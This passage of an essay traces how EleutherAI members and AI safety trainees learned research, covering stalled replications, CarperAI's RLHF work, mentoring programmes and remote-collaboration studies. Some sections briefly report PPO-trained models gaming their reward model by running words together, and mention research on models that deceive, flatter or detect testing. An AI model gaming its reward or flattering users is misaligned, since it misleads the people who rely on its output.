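Linåker and colleagues interviewed people who made the models, not people who tried to learn from them, and did not test what anyone had learned. Still, their findings fit the three records well. People about to attempt a training run are best placed to use a chronicle of one. The same Ai2 developer said it was very valuable to see how other teams had approached a problem, because there were so many possible choices. A beginner can read the same pages but has no run on which to try out the advice. The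 speedrun offers beginners more, mainly because a contestant can do most of the work on a single GPU. One of METR's two contributors set 18 records for about $3,000, starting on a processor that Google provided free.

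## Stalled projects, departures and the move to paid staff

EleutherAI's volunteers built several language models, but other projects its members started fell short. Two of them had clear results to match: AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and OpenAI's work on training language models with human preferences. In spring 2022 the server went quiet as leaders left for paid jobs.

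### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020, months before DeepMind explained in detail how it worked. On 2 January 2021 Phil Wang, who had rechecked the training data for EleutherAI's first models, and Eric Alcaide began building their own version. EleutherAI recalled that the project's channel soon attracted biologists and chemists and that by June the group had its own server. In July the replication was still unfinished, though members had started several other biology projects.

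Wang's notes, which survive in a copy on GitHub, set out a plan to write the program gradually as details came out, then predict the shape of every available protein sequence and give the results away. At that stage the volunteers mainly lacked concealed knowledge, which they could not get by talking to one another. After DeepMind published its code and the model's parameters, Wang changed the goal to translating that code into PyTorch, a more widely used machine-learning library, with a few improvements. Wang's description of the program still begins "To eventually become", though according to Ecosyste.ms the last change to it came in October 2022.

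DeepMind's release let people run AlphaFold2 but left out the code and data for training it. Another team, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), finished the job by rebuilding both in *OpenFold*. They chose about 270,000 sets of related protein sequences from some 15 million, added about 132,000 structures that biologists had worked out, and trained a model from scratch that matched AlphaFold2's accuracy. OpenFold does exactly the same calculations as AlphaFold2, so it can run with DeepMind's parameters. Programmers can therefore check their code against a working original before they train anything.

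The server that grew out of Wang and Alcaide's project became OpenBioML, a community for people working on AI and biology. EleutherAI wrote on LessWrong that OpenBioML had collaborated on the study with researchers at Harvard and Columbia. Biderman is one of its authors, but Wang and Alcaide are not. EleutherAI called its role minor and said it had mostly helped with interpretability, computing power and advice on using large clusters.

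A shortage of hardware can only partly explain why the volunteers never finished. Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU hours, less than a third of what EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the model reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, or about eight days on one of CoreWeave's eight-GPU servers. But the volunteers could not have known that in 2021, and EleutherAI was using the cluster for its language model. Once DeepMind had given away a working program, the volunteers also had less reason to do the long, dull work of rebuilding the training data.

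### CarperAI and learning from preferences

In late 2021 Louis Castricato finished a project on preference learning at EleutherAI and began to find a single Discord channel too limiting. Nobody was building an open version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, so in spring 2022 Castricato set out to start a laboratory, CarperAI, to build one. EleutherAI reported that within eight months CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

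OpenAI's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Engineers first train a language model on good answers written by people. They then ask people to choose between pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each pair,

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the right choice a probability of 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 2.13. In the last step, the language model writes new answers and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it to increase

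reward = score − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

CarperAI released trlX, a library for this kind of training, in October 2022. A week later it announced that it would train and release a large model that followed instructions. EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi would train the model, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect people's judgements, and Hugging Face would host the result. Habib wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on the supercomputer of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The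 partners disagreed about whose project it was. CarperAI described itself as a laboratory within EleutherAI, while Habib called it a subsidiary of Stability AI.

The 70-billion-parameter model does not seem to have appeared. CarperAI's page on Hugging Face lists summarizing models, models that edit code, and versions of Pythia that read longer texts. The largest model with RLHF is StableVicuna, which has 13 billion parameters and came out in spring 2023. Stability AI described it as a further-trained version of Vicuna, which other researchers had made from Meta's LLaMA. The human preference data came from the volunteer project Open Assistant, Anthropic and Stanford. Users had to apply to Meta for the original LLaMA parameters and combine them with a file of changes. CarperAI had carried out the preference training it promised, but with a model and data that others had produced.

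### Twenty-five details

CarperAI also tried to repeat published results. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts as their main test. People preferred summaries from their PPO models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, to those from the same models before PPO more than 70 per cent of the time. Havrilla and colleagues considered this comparable to OpenAI's results, but the comparison is loose because the OpenAI figure they cited was for preference over summaries written by people.

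They did record which settings mattered. PPO needed batches of at least 128 examples and a learning rate about a tenth of the usual one for the first step. If training went on too long, the model learned to score well on the reward model rather than write what people preferred, so they stopped early. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on using trlX for the same task, warned readers to subtract the score of a human-written summary from each score and to include the KL penalty.

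Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the behaviour of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. The code was public, but some of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, and the old software would run only on eight GPUs of one type, which a single Amazon service offered. The researchers got it running, compared its learning curves with those of their own program, and listed the details they had needed to copy. One was dividing the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature. This looks minor, but when they left it out in an informal test, KL divergence rose too fast and the results got worse.

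Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues then took on the summarizing task in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), using EleutherAI's Pythia models. They were the first to openly reproduce the way OpenAI's results improved with model size. Summaries from their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. The paper lists 25 implementation details.

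Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can interfere with PPO. PPO compares the probability a model gives to an answer now with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The two should be equal before any update, but dropout makes them differ at random, and PPO responds as if the model had changed. Another problem involves the special token that marks the end of a text. Many programmers also use it to pad short texts to a standard length, and tell the program to ignore the padding. The program then ignores the real endings too, so the model never learns to stop. The trlX tutorial's code for the reward model uses one token for both purposes. That may do little harm in a model that only scores summaries, but someone who did the same in the first step could get a summarizer that keeps writing after the summary is complete.

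Huang and colleagues had to infer some details. OpenAI's paper reported training on a million examples, but the dataset had only 116,722, so they guessed that OpenAI had gone through it repeatedly. They noticed that OpenAI's summaries always ended properly and suspected that its program gave a fixed score of −1 to any that did not. They and Hugging Face both thought the paper misstated the random starting values of the reward model's last layer. The paper gives these as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1). But in the usual notation the second number is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so the two agree if the code's figure is a standard deviation, as it normally would be. A reader could have settled this by asking one of OpenAI's researchers.

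Even with all this written down, some runs failed. In two runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, KL reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalties were only 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, which the models more than offset with the higher scores they got by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. But the reward had gone up as intended, so a beginner who watched only that curve would have thought the training was going well.

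### Why the large model never came

Huang and colleagues gave three reasons why open groups had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF: small details could upset the training, it was hard to evaluate how well models followed instructions, and each attempt took a long time. The first reason describes a shortage of know-how, mostly relational, because OpenAI had published code for the summarizing work and a patient reader could find in it much of what the paper left out.

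Know-how about human preferences was harder to get, even for specialists. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, from early 2024, Castricato described training several models, each with a different tenth of the preference data removed. The models behaved differently, but it was very hard to say how, and almost impossible to tell which missing examples had caused the difference. The host, who had worked on RLHF at Hugging Face, said that Castricato had supplied most of the information for the host's first article on the subject there, so much of the open knowledge about RLHF seems to have depended on asking one person.

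These gaps could have made a 70-billion-parameter model worse, but they don't explain why CarperAI released nothing of that size. It lacked the base model, which engineers train on ordinary text before RLHF begins. By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the planned model needed 1.4 trillion tokens of text and about ten times the computation used for GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI had never managed a run that large, so a lack of skill in large-scale training remains a possible explanation. Money seems a less likely obstacle, at least at the start. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* noted that Stability AI had announced $101 million of new funding in the same week as CarperAI's plan. That funding doesn't show whether CarperAI got enough of Stability's computing time.

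The plan probably stalled because it no longer served much purpose. ChatGPT came out about six weeks after the announcement, and in February 2023 Meta gave researchers LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters. CarperAI could now practise RLHF without first paying for a base model. By then its small staff was also working on code models, a new version of the Pile and OpenELM, a library for evolving programs with the help of language models. The public record doesn't settle the question, but a lack of attention seems a better explanation than a lack of data, since three human preference datasets were free to use by the spring.

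### The lull of 2022

CarperAI's founding was one of several departures. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, which officially launched in March 2022. Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J, and Leo Gao joined OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the people who knew how to build image generators. Tanishq Abraham started MedARC, a medical AI group. Biderman stayed, but worked heavily on BigScience that year.

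EleutherAI called April to July 2022 its "identity crisis" and recalled that members sometimes wondered if the group was over. Each project that moved elsewhere drew more people off the server, and EleutherAI led almost no research in this period apart from writing up VQGAN-CLIP.

Leahy blamed the lack of pay, saying that people would not do boring work for free. He compared running EleutherAI to herding very clever, easily distracted cats. Biderman eventually agreed that the group was too chaotic. EleutherAI was in effect teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to use those skills without pay.

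Both diagnoses need qualification. Volunteers had done plenty of boring work on the Pile, and Golding had spent a month collecting and processing data, so unpaid people will do dull jobs for a while if the goal excites them. By mid-2022 the goal was less exciting, because EleutherAI had started in order to give researchers a large language model and other organisations were now releasing bigger ones. By the end of the year GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among public models. The lull may have come partly because the group had already done much of what it set out to do. Leahy and Biderman were also explaining organisations they were building, which gave each of them a reason to think the old arrangement could not last.

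Neither of them said that working apart had stopped members from teaching each other or caused a project to stall. Biderman's complaint suggests that people learned a good deal and left because of what they had learned.

### An office and a public server

Leahy and Black responded by hiring people. Conjecture began with three founders and five employees in a rented shared office, which EleutherAI called a "cramped, musky WeWork", and grew to 18 full-time staff. It worked on interpretability, software for training and running models quickly, and broader questions in alignment. In December 2022 it published the sparse autoencoder report that members of EleutherAI's server later replicated. Its public Discord server was mainly for letting people test its tools.

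Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit institute. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that more than 20 regular contributors were working full-time on research. It said its biggest obstacle had been that most contributors could not keep up research alongside a forty-hour job. Biderman would run the institute with Shivanshu Purohit and Curtis Huebner, who posted as AI_WAIFU, and Leahy joined its board. Donations and grants funded the institute. EleutherAI kept its server open to the public and continued to organise its research there.

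The two remedies help separate the effects of pay and co-location, though not cleanly. Conjecture paid people, put them in one office, gave them managers and made more of their work private all at once, so if it did better than EleutherAI had, the office might have had little to do with it. EleutherAI began paying people without opening an office, and work picked up again. In December 2022 it released Pythia, which Biderman had been planning for almost a year and on which Hailey Schoelkopf and Purohit did much of the work. Nearly a dozen people were soon working on interpretability papers, and their channel became so crowded that EleutherAI had to split it. This suggests that the group could recover without meeting in person.

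The comparison does not show that pay alone caused the recovery. Biderman had also brought visible projects back to the server, and EleutherAI had turned from building ever larger models to studying them, which needs less hardware and less coordination. CarperAI had paid staff and a rich sponsor and still didn't deliver its main project. The comparison also lacks a group of unpaid volunteers who shared an office. If such a group had lasted longer than EleutherAI's volunteers did, that would suggest that working side by side helps keep people.

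### EleutherAI in late 2026

EleutherAI is still small, reporting 15 full-time and part-time staff. That looks like a decline from the 20 or more full-time contributors of 2023, although other organisations may have employed some of those contributors. EleutherAI's *Staff* lists 13 people. Seven work on language models, evaluation and computing, and three work on interpretability. The others are Biderman, Biderman's assistant and the head of policy.

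Several of them started as outside contributors to projects on the server. Quentin Anthony, who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, is now head of high-performance computing. Nora Belrose is head of interpretability, and Mohammad Aflah Khan is on the technical staff. The list does not include Purohit, Huebner or any of the three founders.

The institute divides its work into three areas. It provides materials for other researchers, such as openly licensed training text, the GPT-NeoX software and Pythia. It studies how models learn and how to evaluate them, and builds models for mathematics and biology. Its safety research includes safeguards meant to survive retraining by people who download a model. It also covers deception, flattery and models that detect when they are being tested. EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers and over 100 million downloads of its models.

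### What the hirings show

A job offer is a fairly demanding outside measure of skill, because an employer who hires badly loses money. OpenAI, which had built GPT-3, hired two of the people who had tried to replicate it. Biderman also had offers from companies that made language models. These employers evidently thought people who had worked on a Discord server could do the same work as their own researchers.

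A job offer does not show where someone learned their skills. Wes Brown said that EleutherAI had led to a career in machine-learning infrastructure, but Brown already knew high-performance computing. Leahy credited EleutherAI with giving him the skills and friendships he needed for his next step. Purohit said in 2021 that friends he made on the server had helped him a great deal in finding his first stable job. Friends can recommend someone, and a public record of finished models makes a recommendation easier to believe, so the server may have helped people prove their ability as well as gain it. EleutherAI also named the people who got jobs but not those who applied without success.

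The strongest evidence concerns skills that hardly anyone had when the group began. In 2020, few people outside large companies had trained a model with billions of parameters, and in early 2021, steering an image generator with CLIP was new to everyone. Members who later got paid work in these fields therefore probably developed much of their skill at EleutherAI, through practice, even if no one taught them.

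EleutherAI then lost much of that skill, because it could keep departing members' code but not their ability to judge what to do next. After its image researchers joined Stability AI, their research gradually moved off the server, even though Stability let them publish it and some, including Crowson, went on collaborating with members. With many of its alignment researchers at Conjecture and OpenAI, EleutherAI admitted that it was not well placed to do alignment research outside interpretability. Newcomers could still read these people's old messages in the channels, but could no longer watch them work every day.

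The loss was partial. Gao kept taking part in alignment discussions on the server, and Leahy offered advice when stepping down. BigScience had taken up Biderman's time, but through it Biderman met Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel, who became important contributors to EleutherAI. The Tuned Lens stalled when Igor Ostrovsky, one of its three developers, started a company and the others were busy. Biderman was still at EleutherAI when Belrose took it up, so Belrose could question someone who had done the earlier work as well as read it.

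## Teaching alignment research online and in shared offices

EleutherAI could replace the people it lost only if newcomers learned to do research. Its mentored online programme for beginners, the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), grew out of a conversation in the server's off-topic channel in 2025. Other organisations were already teaching alignment research remotely, and some paid for people to come to Berkeley or London.

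### The Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI held the first SOAR in August 2025, with no budget and little time to prepare. The organisers collected 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the safety group Apart and elsewhere. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500 in two weeks, and accepted 142 people. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 participants (70 per cent of those accepted) were still active.

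Some participants kept working for months afterwards, and conference workshops accepted at least four of their papers. According to EleutherAI, most of the participants involved had never published before. The four papers list 27 authors between them, so most of the 99 probably had no accepted paper by May 2026, when EleutherAI described the results. Three of the papers were about piano music, audio compression, and how well image models understand space. The fourth, about a way to reduce false statements by language models, is the only one close to alignment.

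This is impressive for an event without a budget, but it doesn't show how much the participants learned. The organisers turned away more than 350 people and presumably kept the ones who looked most capable. Some of those they accepted might have written a paper that year anyway, and nobody seems to have checked what the rejected applicants did. If EleutherAI had chosen at random from the applicants it thought good enough, it could have compared those it accepted with those it turned away a year later.

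One participant, a physicist, went on to MATS, a training programme Cunningham had also attended. The physicist thought SOAR had made the difference between looking like a serious applicant and like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". This is a benefit to the physicist's CV, regardless of what they learned. Another participant said that working remotely with mentors had taught them when to ask the right questions, which helps with mismatched salience.

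The 2026 edition of EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lasted five weeks and listed projects for one to ten participants, who were to work 6 to 30 hours a week. Mentors had made many of the decisions in advance. In one project, participants would train sparse autoencoders from different random starts and see how many features the autoencoders shared. The mentor had already chosen the question, the first model and the first method of comparison. This is good practice in running experiments, but participants don't have to decide whether the question is worth asking. In an astronomy project for one or two people, however, participants were to direct the project with a mentor's guidance. EleutherAI does not seem to have published results from the 2026 edition.

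### What happened to people who took part

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is an entirely remote programme that pairs beginners with mentors for three months of part-time work. It doesn't require applicants to have research experience, and it looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that one project in autumn 2025 attracted 249 applications and another only five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13 per cent got a place, compared with 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten. In 2026 Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a single round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

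AI Safety Camp, another online programme, puts participants into small teams. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects, each requiring ten hours a week and a weekly meeting.

MATS is more selective, making about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Fellows work in Berkeley or London, or remotely if their mentor prefers. MATS gave each fellow housing, meals, a research manager, $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing. LASR Labs runs a similar full-time programme in London. ARENA, also in London, is a five-week course in the machine-learning skills that safety researchers use. It had 26 participants in early summer 2026.

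| Programme | Format | Help from experts | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Remote, three months, 5–20 hours a week | Mentor, 2–10 hours a week | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs, counting all of Kairos's programmes |
| AI Safety Camp | Remote, about 100 hours in all | Mentor, often only occasionally | 8 of 101 participants plausibly changed career |
| MATS | Mainly in person, 12 weeks | Mentor and research manager | 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
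| LASR Labs | In person, full-time | Supervisor | 90 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA | In person, five weeks | Taught course | Average enjoyment of 8.8 out of 10 |

The 80 per cent figure for MATS and the 8 per cent figure for AI Safety Camp measure different things, so the gap between them is not strong evidence for meeting in person. MATS counted everyone who works in the field, including people who would have got there anyway. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count only the people whose careers the camp had changed. They traced 101 participants from three camps, all held online. Of these, 21 first published work on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. They then excluded 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

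In a separate survey of AI Safety Camp participants, 17 of 24 people, or 71 per cent, said they worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, which is not far below MATS's figure. But only four thought the camp had been pivotal. If it made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the share falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6 per cent. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and two directors of the consultancy that carried it out had attended the camp. Even so, Holton, who investigated, had expected to find almost nobody whose career had changed. Holton and Yagudin could find no similar estimate for MATS.

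MATS fellows also spend much longer on their projects. At 40 hours a week they would work 480 hours, while SPAR's participants work roughly 65 to 260. MATS could make a better comparison by reporting its remote fellows' results separately. But mentors decide who works remotely, so remote and in-person fellows might differ in other ways.

More than one organisation can take credit for the same work. MATS's website lists the sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues among its fellows' publications, although the researchers did much of the work through EleutherAI's server.

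In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than learning skills directly. Skill improvement was the most common single answer, so the survey supports that conclusion only if several categories are added together. MATS also warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

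ARENA's ratings are even weaker evidence of learning. Participants rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10 in the autumn 2025 course and 9.7 in the following winter's course, but people can enjoy five weeks in London without becoming better researchers. ARENA's exercises are also online, and SPAR advises applicants to work through them. A test could therefore compare people who did the exercises at home with people who did them in London, but no such comparison seems to exist.

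### Why organisations pay for shared offices

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office in September 2023. LISA lists ARENA, Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, among the first organisations there. In its case for funding, LISA described the office as a "melting pot" of researchers with different views. The office also offered cheaper desks, legal and immigration support, and some stability and accountability for people who would otherwise work alone, all of which would be useful even if nobody there taught anyone else.

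Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has given the office at least two grants. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* describes a grant of £640,000 over two years, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes a further £1,268,000.

People who used the office reported learning from each other. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, one visitor recalled very useful conversations about autoencoders with Hoagy Cunningham. A stranger could have asked Cunningham about them on Discord, but it is easier to start talking without a question ready in an office. BlueDot Impact said in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that casual conversations and talks had improved its courses, and that it had found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the British government. A MATS scholar quoted in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*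 said they worked better there than at home, but that high fees kept many people away. LISA chose which comments to publish, so they are not a fair sample.

Kairos runs in-person programmes to help people commit to a career or find a role, rather than to teach them to do research. It considers short workshops the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to work on it full-time, and it planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. It also runs a residency with Constellation, which has a shared office in Berkeley, for people who organise projects. Kairos's own staff work mostly remotely and meet for three retreats a year.

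The best evidence that people learn something by being around other researchers comes from MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni. 82 per cent said their peers had given them much of the programme's value, and 72 per cent said their mentors had. One described getting a better picture of the field as "an osmosis process" involving seminars, other participants and conversations at parties. This sounds like collective tacit knowledge. But another valued having two months without thinking about food or logistics. MATS provided both contact with other researchers and free time, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed.

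*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, based on interviews with some of the online camp's participants and mentors, reports that participants cared little about meeting in person and tended to think they would prefer to work remotely, though they had not tried both. They also got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom could spare only a few hours. Some MATS mentors were short of time too, and their scholars also found them less valuable. A mentor's time may therefore matter more than being in the same room.

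### People who cannot move

MATS pays for housing and travel, but fellows have to be free for 12 weeks, which rules out many people with children, jobs or university courses. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme designed for such people. According to Kairos, SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, a reach that a single office could hardly match.

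Remote programmes are also much cheaper. Holton and Yagudin assumed that AI Safety Camp would have about 100 participants a year and spend between $60,000 and $300,000, or $600 to $3,000 a person. The living allowance and computing budget for one MATS fellow come to $27,000, excluding housing, meals and staff. A MATS fellow may well learn more than a camp participant, but $27,000 could fund at least nine people at the camp.

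MATS rejects most applicants. Even if learning in person is better, those applicants may have to choose between a remote programme and studying alone, so a fair assessment of remote teaching should include that comparison. EleutherAI has argued that published models and code are not enough for people outside the main laboratories, who also need computing power, mentors and a chance to lead their own work. A remote programme can provide all of these, although SOAR and SPAR give beginners more help with carrying out a project than with choosing one.

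### Which skills take longest to learn

Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's autoencoders in 2023, leads a safety team at Google DeepMind. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. In 2025 Nanda published long guides to learning interpretability research, in which he grouped skills by how soon a learner finds out whether a decision was right.

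| Time until feedback | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and running an experiment, fixing ordinary bugs, reading a single result |
| Days | Understanding the main ideas, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to give up on a project, spotting a bad idea before trying it |
| Months, sometimes years | Coming up with good research ideas |

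The slower decisions depend on research taste. Nanda describes it as partly a quick feeling that something is promising or wrong, and partly knowledge that a researcher can explain. He thinks people mostly learn it, but slowly, because they get few chances to see how a choice turned out. A beginner might run ten experiments in a day but need a year to find out whether two projects were good ideas.

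For this reason Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste at first. They should spend at most a month on the basics, then do small projects of one to five days each, taking ideas from a mentor or extending a published paper. After that they can work in sprints of one or two weeks, and should normally drop a project at the end of a sprint unless it is going very well. At AI Safety Camp, participants originally chose their own projects, and some chose badly. Perhaps because of this, the camp later had mentors propose the projects.

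A mentor can help a learner pick up the slower skills faster, because someone who has seen many projects fail can answer the learner's questions immediately. Nanda advises learners to predict what the mentor will say before asking, then find out why any prediction was wrong. Nanda also suggests that they repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed. Readers can practice prediction with papers by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results, but this works less well because journals and conferences publish few failures.

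Nanda also wants learners to use language models heavily. They can summarize a paper to a model and ask what they misunderstood, or have it set exercises. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the summary and wants harsh criticism. He also recommends asking several models the same question and comparing the answers. He advises people learning a new software library to try to write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor. In real research, he advises them to let models do much of the coding but check the most important experiments by recoding them by hand.

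Nanda gave this advice in September 2025, when he thought models often beat beginners but rarely experts, and he expected it to go out of date fast. Models have since improved a lot, as their results in the NanoGPT speedrun show. A learner without a mentor may now be able to get useful criticism of a planned experiment from a model, though it's unclear how much of the model's judgement the learner would pick up.

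### How a mentor changes an experiment

Suppose a learner trains a probe, a simple classifier, on a language model's activations, and the probe distinguishes true statements from false ones with 95 per cent accuracy. She concludes that the model represents truth internally and plans to spend two weeks repeating the experiment on ten more models.

Her mentor asks to see 20 of the statements, chosen at random, and notices that nearly all the false ones contain the word "not". The learner checks the full set of 1,000 and finds the word in 475 of the 500 false statements and only 25 of the 500 true ones. Labelling every statement with "not" as false and the rest as true would therefore be right 475 + 475 = 950 times, or 95 per cent, which matches her probe's score without using any information about truth.

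The mentor suggests that the learner instead spend an afternoon testing the same probe on new statements, half true and half false, with "not" equally common in both halves. The simple rule would score 50 per cent on these statements. If the probe also falls to about 50 per cent, the two-week study would only have repeated the mistake on ten more models. If it stays near 95, she can rule out this explanation and has a better reason to continue.

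Most of this exchange would work in a chat channel. The learner can post her plan and the 20 statements, and the mentor can explain the problem in a few sentences. Writing even has an advantage. If she records her prediction of the mentor's answer beforehand, she can't later persuade herself that she saw the problem coming.

It is harder to make sure the mentor sees the plan in time. The learner thinks she has already established the result, so she has no reason to ask about it, but in an office she might mention it over lunch. Nanda suggests a Slack or Discord channel can serve as a research log, which would give a remote mentor the same chance to hear about it, if the mentor reads the log.

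The mentor may also find it hard to explain why the dataset seemed the right place to look. Nanda's advice to "read your data" is good, but a real project has dozens of possible faults, and researchers don't have time to check them all. The learner will probably need to see the mentor choose among them many times before she can do it herself. She may be able to watch these choices remotely, since Nanda was surprised by how much even a weekly meeting helped the people he supervised.

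He recommends programming alongside someone more experienced to pick up tacit knowledge, and two people can do this over a shared screen. He has also posted videos of himself doing research. He thinks researchers in the exploratory stage of a project should produce a new chart every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough, and viewers can watch him work at that pace, which would be hard to learn from a finished paper. Viewers still need someone to comment on their own choices, however.

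## What studies of distance and remote work find

EleutherAI's history can't show how much its members lost by working apart, because there is no otherwise identical group that worked in one building. Economists and other researchers have compared much larger samples of people who work side by side and people who don't. Most found that working apart has disadvantages, especially for beginners, but they disagree about how large these are and whether they are shrinking.

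### Code reviews at an online retailer

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied how much feedback engineers at a large American online retailer gave each other. These engineers, who reviewed each other's code on GitHub and chatted on Slack, were the group most like EleutherAI's programmers.

The retailer's headquarters had two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between the two, sometimes because a new hire could not get a desk near the rest. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers made 29,809 changes to the main code and received 174,014 comments on them. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team shared a building got 1.92 more comments per change than engineers on split teams. After the pandemic closed the offices, the gap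 shrank to 0.57. The difference, 1.35 comments, is an estimate of how much sitting together had added. After allowing for differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues put it at 1.47 comments, or 18.3 per cent.

Working in two buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback between engineers as much as working several states apart. Engineers who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if even one teammate worked in the other building, because the whole team then tended to meet by video.

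New and young engineers lost the most feedback when the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues detected no effect on engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, apparently because they spent more time helping.

Because comments show how much teaching went on but not how much anyone learned, Emanuel and colleagues also looked at code quality after the company called people back to the office three days a week. Engineers whose teammates were based in the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs, which occurred in 3.5 per cent of changes overall. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together also continued to write better code when everyone worked remotely, so some of what they had learned seems to have lasted.

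The study covers one company, which did not assign teams at random, and the pandemic changed much more than where people sat. But comments from outside an engineer's own team showed no similar change, which makes it less likely that engineers whose teams sat together had projects that needed more feedback.

### Learning a collaborator's field

Frank van der Wouden, a geographer, and Hyejin Youn of the Kellogg School of Management looked for signs of learning in scholars' careers. They searched for scholars who worked with collaborators from another field and later published a solo paper in that field, according to RealKM's *Do we learn as well when working remotely?* (2024). A materials scientist who wrote a paper with chemists and then a solo chemistry paper had presumably learned some chemistry. The pair counted a collaboration as local if the two people worked within about 700 metres of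 each other.

The study covered 17.6 million publications by 1.7 million scholars. According to HKU Bulletin's *The Distance between Us* (2023), people who collaborated at a distance learned 57 per cent less than similar people who collaborated locally. The magazine does not give the underlying rates, so a large relative difference could still affect few people. Trust had mattered in the sapphire case, and Van der Wouden thought it might explain this difference too, because collaborators build trust more easily face to face and need it before they will share their latest work.

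Solo papers are a strict measure of learning, because most scientists who learn something from a colleague never publish alone in that colleague's field. Scientists who already want to change fields may also look for a collaborator nearby. And a materials scientist who works 700 metres from a chemistry department can attend its seminars, so they may not have learned all their chemistry from the collaborator.

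### Who comes up with the idea

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, which *Nature* published the following year, asked whether remote teams make fewer breakthroughs. They compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. To measure how far a paper broke with earlier work, they used

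D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C),

where A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only its references. If A is 50, B is 20 and C is 30, D is 0.3. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, because later authors cited it and ignored what came before.

Among teams in one city, 28 per cent of papers had a D above zero, compared with 22 per cent when the members were more than 600 kilometres apart. But remote teams also differ in size, field and experience. After allowing for these and other differences, including who the authors were, Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point, with 20.4 per cent for teams in one city and 19.5 per cent for remote ones. For patents the figures were 58.2 and 56.5 per cent.

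The division of labour changed more. Lin and colleagues collected statements of who did what from 89,575 papers in four journals and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team. The table shows how often these scientists took part in each task.

| Task | Team in one city | Remote team |
|---|---|---|
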